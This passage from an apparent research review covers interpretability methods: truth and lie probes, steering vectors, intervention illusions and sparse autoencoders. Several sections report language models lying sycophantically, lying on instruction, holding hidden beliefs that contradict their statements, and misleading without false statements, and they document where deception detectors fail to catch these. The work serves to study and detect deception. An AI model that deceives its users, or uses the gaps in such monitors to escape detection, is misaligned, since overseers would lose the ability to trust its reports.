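Probes trained on "larger than" alone did much worse on "smaller than". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", that classifier had an accuracy of 0.00, presumably because wording that goes with truth in one dataset goes with falsehood in the other. The probe's accuracy was 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model, hardly better than wording alone, and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model, close to guessing but far above wording alone. Marks and Tegmark's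 plots show the same change, with true and false statements in the two datasets separating along opposite directions in the smaller model and along a shared direction in the larger one.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting probable text. For statements about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest model gives it is 0.85. For the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on datasets where truth correlates with probability, but worse than chance on some where it does not. The truth directions therefore represent more than how probable the text is. But Marks and Tegmark say that statements this simple cannot show whether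 the directions represent truth or whether a statement is commonly believed or easy to verify.

### Two directions, or two stages

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failures on negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They proposed that true and false statements differ along two directions, which amounts to

activation ≈ average + t × G + t × s × P,

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, while P reverses under negation. A difference of means over ordinary statements gives G + P, but negated statements separate along G − P. In the Paris example, G is (1, 0) and P is (0, 2). Training on both types of statement cancels P. The resulting classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95%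 accuracy.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this result depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same type, but up to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes trained on later layers worked on both types.

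At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, G became dominant and P's share shrank. The two-dimensional structure therefore looks like a stage of processing, at least in this model, rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

### Harder questions, new wording and other lies

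Truth directions transferred poorly when checking a statement required counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about truth in the harder task, but mostly along a different direction. The statements with five cities were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

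Superficial changes to the text can also affect how well probes work. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which truth probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typos. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the style reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance, while training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection.

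Other tests concern lying, where the model produces a falsehood despite having the correct information. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lying, where the model answers a science question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user says they believe it.

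The probes also failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The dataset for this test labels a true statement as the lie, because the user expects a false one. A probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The probes' AUROC was about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes trained on instructed lying. In the training data, the same answer was honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. The probes transferred almost perfectly to AI Liar, a dataset with the same design, but much less well to role-play, where the deception is in the content of the answer. They may have learned to detect the instruction to lie more than deception itself.

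*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model, with only 12 facts per subject. All the lies followed the same template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have detected the template.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models, instead of using probes, to report whether an answer was a lie. A detector made this way is far more flexible than a single direction, but it still did much worse on new types of lie.

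| Study | Training data | New data | AUROC, same type of data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues, layers 4–10 | Cities, without "not" | Cities, with "not" | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues, layer 25 | Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | Near 1 | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | Five types of truth | Sycophantic lying | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
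| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours*, best probe | Instructed lying | AI Liar | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours*, best probe | Instructed lying | Role-play | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| *Rift* | Lies about one subject | Lies about another subject | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, fine-tuned models | Half of the lie types | The other half | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

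The scores on familiar data are all close to perfect and give no hint of which detectors will transfer.

Role-play is difficult partly because it is unclear what a probe should report. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the same character gave both correct and incorrect answers. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted a similar difficulty.

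Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Detectors that had worked on models prompted to lie, including two activation probes, did much worse on these models. A detector that used the models' written reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, so even a perfect probe for false statements would miss some deception.

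### One direction or many?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes failed to transfer between tasks, and concludes that the directions separating correct answers from mistakes depend on the task. Ying and colleagues reply that a probe trained on one domain may mix a general direction with others that work only in that domain. Such a probe could fail to transfer even if a general direction exists.

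Researchers trained one probe on all their datasets together, including both types of lying on which other probes had failed. It did well on every dataset, so a single direction can separate truth from falsehood in all these domains. After removing the directions that the domains share, they also found directions that worked in only one domain. But the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its success does not show that it would detect an unfamiliar type of lie.

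### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The choice of data can be just as misleading when a researcher starts with a neuron and looks for a label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They took the sentences from several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from the website Quora. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another could have a quite different one. The same was true of directions that combine many neurons.

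"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to each dataset covering only a small part of written English and to BERT giving similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. The sentences whose activations lie furthest along a direction are therefore often close to one another and share a theme, but the theme depends on which sentences the dataset contains.

A label based on a neuron's top examples is supported only for the collection of text they came from, even if the examples look consistent. Examples from a second collection test the label better than more examples from the first. If the themes differ between collections, the neuron may be polysemantic, or it may track something broader that each collection shows only in part. Top examples alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

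### What predicts transfer

Training on varied data often helps a direction hold on other datasets, particularly when the variety breaks a specific correlation. Marks and Tegmark improved transfer by training on statements together with their opposites. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the results for Mistral 7B by 42 percentage points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions, but the gains for GPT-2 models were at most about 5 points.

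However, Hopkins and colleagues found that training on several types of lie together did not improve detection of new types. Superficial similarity best predicted transfer in their experiments. For example, training on a model's false claims that it could not draw pictures with text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretending to be incapable. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

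Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt pair used to create the honest and dishonest examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance between deception probes. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend deciding which type of deception matters and training a probe for it.

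Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Adding the question also helped the direction found on arithmetic transfer to statements about cities, but not to the harder counting tasks.

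The evidence suggests that truth directions transfer best when taken from the middle layers or later, after the model has separated truth from features such as negation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt, and found that probes in the middle layers usually still recovered the correct answer. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which compares a model's activations for opposite answers to the same question.

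Directions often transfer better in larger models, as in Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. But a larger model does not guarantee good transfer. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, Cooney's detectors improved with model capability on prompted lying, but they did much worse on the models with hidden beliefs. Training a model as a chatbot can also make transfer worse. In Ying and colleagues' tests of Llama 70B, probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it.

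The most accurate predictor compares the probes themselves. For probes with weights a and b, Ying and colleagues calculated

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ describes how the activations in the test data vary together. This equals the correlation between the two probes' readings on that data. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the new similarity is 0.99 / 1.01, or about 0.98. The two probes give nearly the same readings, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

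Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two truth directions that look unrelated by cosine similarity may therefore classify the same data similarly. However, the calculation needs a probe trained on labeled examples from the new dataset, and anyone with those examples can measure transfer directly.

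## Does changing a direction change behaviour as its label predicts?

A probe that works on every dataset still does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lee and colleagues point out that much of the literature does not distinguish between detecting information and showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's activations along a direction and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

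Changing a direction is a stronger test of its label than correlation, because changing a signal that the network doesn't use has no effect. But an effect doesn't prove that the label is right. A large enough change along almost any direction disrupts the output, and changing a direction that mixes several features changes all of them. Later layers may also respond to an artificial activation in a way they never do in normal operation. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, because the change may have been too weak or the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

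### Adding, removing and swapping

For an activation h and a direction v of length one, the two standard operations are

steering: h → h + αv,

ablation: h → h − (v · h)v,

where α sets the strength. Ablation is a special case of a more general operation,

h → h + (c − v · h)v,

which sets the reading to any chosen value c. If c is the reading from a different input, the operation is a swap, like the one Tigges and colleagues used on pairs of film reviews. A swap keeps the reading within the range that occurs naturally, whereas steering can push it far outside. The same operation also works on a subspace, which is a set of several directions whose readings the researcher replaces together.

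### Controls for chance and for damage

To check that an effect depends on the particular direction, researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction, changing the activations by the same amount. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues use a stricter control. They shuffle the training examples between the groups with and without the concept, then compute the difference of means as usual. The resulting direction comes from the same activations as the real one but has no systematic connection with the concept.

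A model can also mention a concept constantly while producing nonsense. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, therefore had a language model rate each steered response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it is relevant to the user's instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). They combined the ratings as

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

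with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. A response rated 2 for concept and relevance but 1 for fluency scores 1.5. A response full of the concept but unrelated to the instruction scores 0, although its average rating could be as high as 1.33.

For every method Wu and colleagues tried, relevance fell steadily as they increased the steering strength. In the earlier of the layers they steered, even the concept rating eventually fell. A report that steering "works" therefore means little unless it also gives the strength used and how much the output degraded at that strength.

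### How the effect varies between prompts

A positive average effect can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering raises a model's preference for an answer by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average is still an increase of 1. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to examine effects prompt by prompt. It tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions.

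They built each steering vector as a difference of means, the recipe behind persona vectors. The activations came from the position of the answer, such as "A" or "B", once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other. They then added multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured

gap = model's score for the target answer − its score for the other answer.

The vector's steerability for that prompt is the slope of the gap against the multiple. If the gap rises from 1 to 3 as the multiple goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

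Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the prompts had negative slopes. This was partly because the vectors had picked up the format of the questions. A vector that favoured the letter "A" would help when "A" was the target answer and hurt when it was not. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the target to guard against this, but many vectors still worked much better for one letter than the other, or for "Yes" than for "No". The preferred answer differed between datasets. These biases accounted for much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

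Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so success depends heavily on the behaviour and how the questions present it. Vectors also transferred fairly well when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem in practice, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

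### When one direction is a poor approximation

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to explain why some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. The study used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind, building each vector from 250 pairs of activations and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

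Two geometric measures predicted which datasets steering would work well on. One is how closely the individual pairs agree. Each pair gives a difference between the activation with the behaviour and the one without it, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If they instead give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because most of each difference cancels out. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, which corresponds to a typical similarity of around 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long.

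The other measure is how well the steering direction separates activations with the behaviour from those without it:

d′ = distance between the two average readings / typical spread within each group.

If the averages are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation in each group is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher d′ was associated with larger effects and with fewer questions on which the effect went the wrong way.

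Braun also trained linear classifiers, which separated the two groups almost completely even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

Braun then built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07, which is nearly at right angles, to 0.86. No kind of prompt was clearly better. With each kind, the vectors pushed the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions, and datasets that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others.

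Braun concludes that the behaviours steering changes unreliably are ones that a single direction approximates badly. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it can work only if roughly the same change turns each activation without the behaviour into one with it. Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so success on prompts like those used to build a vector is evidence only that the representation is locally linear.

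The conclusion is plausible, but Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes mainly from one model. In the same study, adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences from individual pairs agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer more reliably. Agreement between pairs may therefore indicate that a representation is easy to steer without causing the steering to succeed. However, the test questions always had the original format, which may have put vectors from other kinds of prompt at a disadvantage.

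### Steering compared with prompting

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. AxBench instead tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its free-form answers to ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents and tested each method on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. Most methods used 144 training examples per concept. They chose the steering strength separately for each concept using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

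They also measured how well each method detects the concept in new text. The results below are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to several directions) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained change to the model's weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
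| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, by a much larger margin on the 9-billion-parameter model. This result matters for controlling a model but is less relevant to whether a direction has the right label. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that developers train these models specifically to follow instructions, so prompting is a hard baseline to match.

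A direction's accuracy as a detector was a poor guide to the effect of changing it. The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. For autoencoders, choosing the latent that best detected the concept in the training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

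Latents chosen by label scored poorly, at 0.165. This was a direct test of the labels, because the concepts were the latents' own descriptions. The labels may be partly at fault. Wu and colleagues point out that the automatic method used to generate them tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the concepts as often too fine-grained.

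### Later results

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They ran posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept at most the 50 best matches per forum and layer, and tuned each latent's strength separately. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

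This is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels predict. It doesn't show that autoencoders now match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts and the new ones seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between latents and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced a new objective for training the direction, which significantly narrowed the gap between steering and prompting across four sizes of Gemma model. When used to suppress a concept, the steering also kept working under hostile prompts that overcame an instruction not to mention it.

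Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a successful prompt does to the activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method replaces the constant strength with one calculated from each token's activation:

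h → h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × v,

where training sets w, b and v so that the result imitates prompting. It beat earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Some failures of steering may therefore come from applying a useful direction in the wrong places. Braun's study could not have detected this problem, because it measured the effect on a single answer token.

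Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared 23 methods, including one from Heyman and Vandeputte, on the two Gemma models, and tested knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests as well as fluency. Some steering methods made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these caused more overall damage. When the instructions were in other languages, the concept often still appeared, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant. The ranking on AxBench has changed since 2025, but prompting still offers the best balance between control and damage in this wider comparison.

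### The subspace illusion

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect, with no visible damage, and still give a false account of how the network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. A network with three neurons, similar to the example in their paper, shows how it arises. For an input x, the neurons' activations are (x, 0, x), and the network computes

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3.

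The output always equals x, which reaches it only through neuron 3. Neuron 1 also tracks the input, but no other part of the network uses its value. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is never active.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and swaps in readings from the input 3, hoping to change the output from 1 to 3.

| What the researcher swaps | Resulting activations | Output |
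|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Neuron 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The direction in the last row combines neurons 1 and 2. Its reading depends on the input because neuron 1 does. The reading is about 0.71 for the input 1 and 2.12 for the input 3, so swapping in the second reading adds 1 to each neuron. The change to neuron 1 has no effect, but neuron 2 is now active and adds 2 to the output.

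This direction predicts the input perfectly, and swapping its value gives the right output, yet it plays no part in the network's normal computation. Ablating it would mislead the researcher in the same way. For the input 3, ablation gives the activations (1.5, −1.5, 3) and an output of 0, as if the input were 0.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models, both in a task of working out which of two people received something and in the recall of facts. But in the first task, earlier work had already traced where the model stores the relevant information, and a subspace intervention there was faithful to the model's usual computation. They argued that a successful swap needs this kind of additional evidence. In the toy network, swapping neurons 1 and 2 separately exposes the problem, because neither swap has any effect alone. Another warning sign is that neuron 2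 is active after the subspace swap, which never happens on a real input.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to this definition of an illusion. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also argued that the illusions reported in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, though they credited the examples with advancing the field.

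The reply weakens the case for treating every such direction as spurious, but the toy example still shows that we can't tell from a correct output how the network produced it. The same doubt applies to ordinary steering, because adding activity to neuron 2 would reliably raise the toy network's output even though the network never uses that neuron.

### What a successful intervention shows

If steering along a direction changes behaviour more than steering along a random one, and the text stays fluent, that is good evidence that the direction can influence the behaviour tested, in that model and layer, at that strength and on similar prompts. Checking individual prompts also shows how reliable the influence is. To claim that the model normally uses the direction, a researcher also needs evidence of the pathway that produces the behaviour, such as a traced circuit.

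Changing a direction can change behaviour as its label predicts even if other directions also control that behaviour. Researchers first described the refusal of harmful requests as a single direction, and later work found several. The direction may also cover only part of what its label suggests. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction in Claude, which affected what the model reported about a passage's language, but not the language in which it continued the passage.

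## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that belong to the model?

Unlike a probe or a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing a concept first. People or language models label its latents after training. Many of the labels are convincing, but they don't show that the latents belong to the model. The latents might depend on the autoencoder's random seed, or reflect patterns in ordinary text that would appear in almost any network's activations.

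In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) showed that sparse autoencoders could extract thousands of readable latents from a small language model. They took no position on whether models are really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

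fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ. Most of these numbers should be zero for any given input, so the list is a sparse code. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

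The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions dᵢ must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first tracks whether a word starts with L, and the second tracks whether it names an animal. The table shows a dictionary of three latents, with c equal to zero.

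| Latent | Direction | Encoder | "lamp" (3, 0) | "tiger" (0, 4) | "lion" (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | ReLU(x₁ − 3/4 x₂) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | ReLU(x₂ − 4/3 x₁) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | ReLU(5/3 x₁ + 5/4 x₂ − 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For "lion", the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is a perfect reconstruction. Setting latent 1 to 3 and latent 2 to 4 would give the same result, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. Training therefore favours a separate latent for "lion".

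Many recent autoencoders have no such penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This creates a similar pressure, because a single "lion" latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

### Splitting and absorption

Latent 1 in the table looks like a detector for words that start with L, but it is inactive on "lion". This problem is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied it in latents that seem to track a word's first letter. Sometimes such a latent failed to fire on a word that starts with its letter, and a more specific latent carried the information about the letter and influenced the model's output instead. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as a logistic regression probe, and adjusting their settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

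In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a smaller one. For example, a latent for the letter L might split into one for capital L and one for lower-case l. Both descriptions could be accurate, but which one appears depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so researchers cannot learn how many features the model has by counting latents.

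### How latents get their labels

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description as the label. They then gave a separate copy of the model this label and 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to predict which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give about 0.5.

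Testing a label on new texts, including some with weaker activations, is better than judging it by the examples used to write it. But this doesn't test whether the latent affects the model's output, or whether the model learned the pattern at all.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Many of these latents responded to much narrower kinds of input than the neurons did, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

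Before using sparse autoencoders, some researchers tried to avoid polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, by training language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to unrelated things can reduce the model's loss. Suppose four equally common contexts, A to D, each have a different correct next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model must guess among three words in the other contexts, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

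Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder because more powerful sparse coding algorithms might recover features that the model itself could not extract from its activations. The encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract any feature that the encoder can.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens.

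The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations came from references to the bridge. On average, it was the most active latent when the model processed the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

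When the researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a version of the model with this latent turned up, which was available to the public for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The latent's label, based on texts in which it was active, correctly predicted the effect of turning it up on prompts where it was normally inactive. But the researchers set the activation far above its usual range, so the result is weak evidence of what the latent does in normal operation.

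A latent for errors in computer code passed a wider set of tests. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other errors, such as division by zero. Raising its value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

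Weaker activations are harder to label. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each of four labels. The strongest activations fitted consistently, but the fit worsened as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to their paper, objects that most of the time when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. However, they chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the results cannot be generalised to typical latents.

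### The missing curve detectors

The ten single-curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps in the angles they cover. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the latents with the same kind of drawn curves that had revealed the gaps. Some latents closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles in several of the gaps.

This is unusually good evidence because researchers at OpenAI had identified the gaps years earlier and specified what a missing detector would have to do. Usually, someone looks at a latent first and then thinks of a label, so almost any consistent set of examples can count as a success. Nothing in the autoencoder's training refers to curves or angles. Testing with drawn curves also measures each latent's response directly, without relying on anyone's description of photographs.

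Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three latents, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve latents rose.

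Gorton describes the work as a very early report that presents examples, not a systematic test of the method. The experiments examine what activates the new latents, but not how the rest of the network uses them. Since angle is continuous, an autoencoder could divide it among more or fewer latents, so the result does not show how many curve detectors the network has.

### Different seeds, different latents

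If latents belong to the model, an autoencoder retrained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using decoder directions and once using encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

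Two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia autoencoder still appeared in none of the other eight.

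Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was labeled as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a latent with a good label did not always reappear in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

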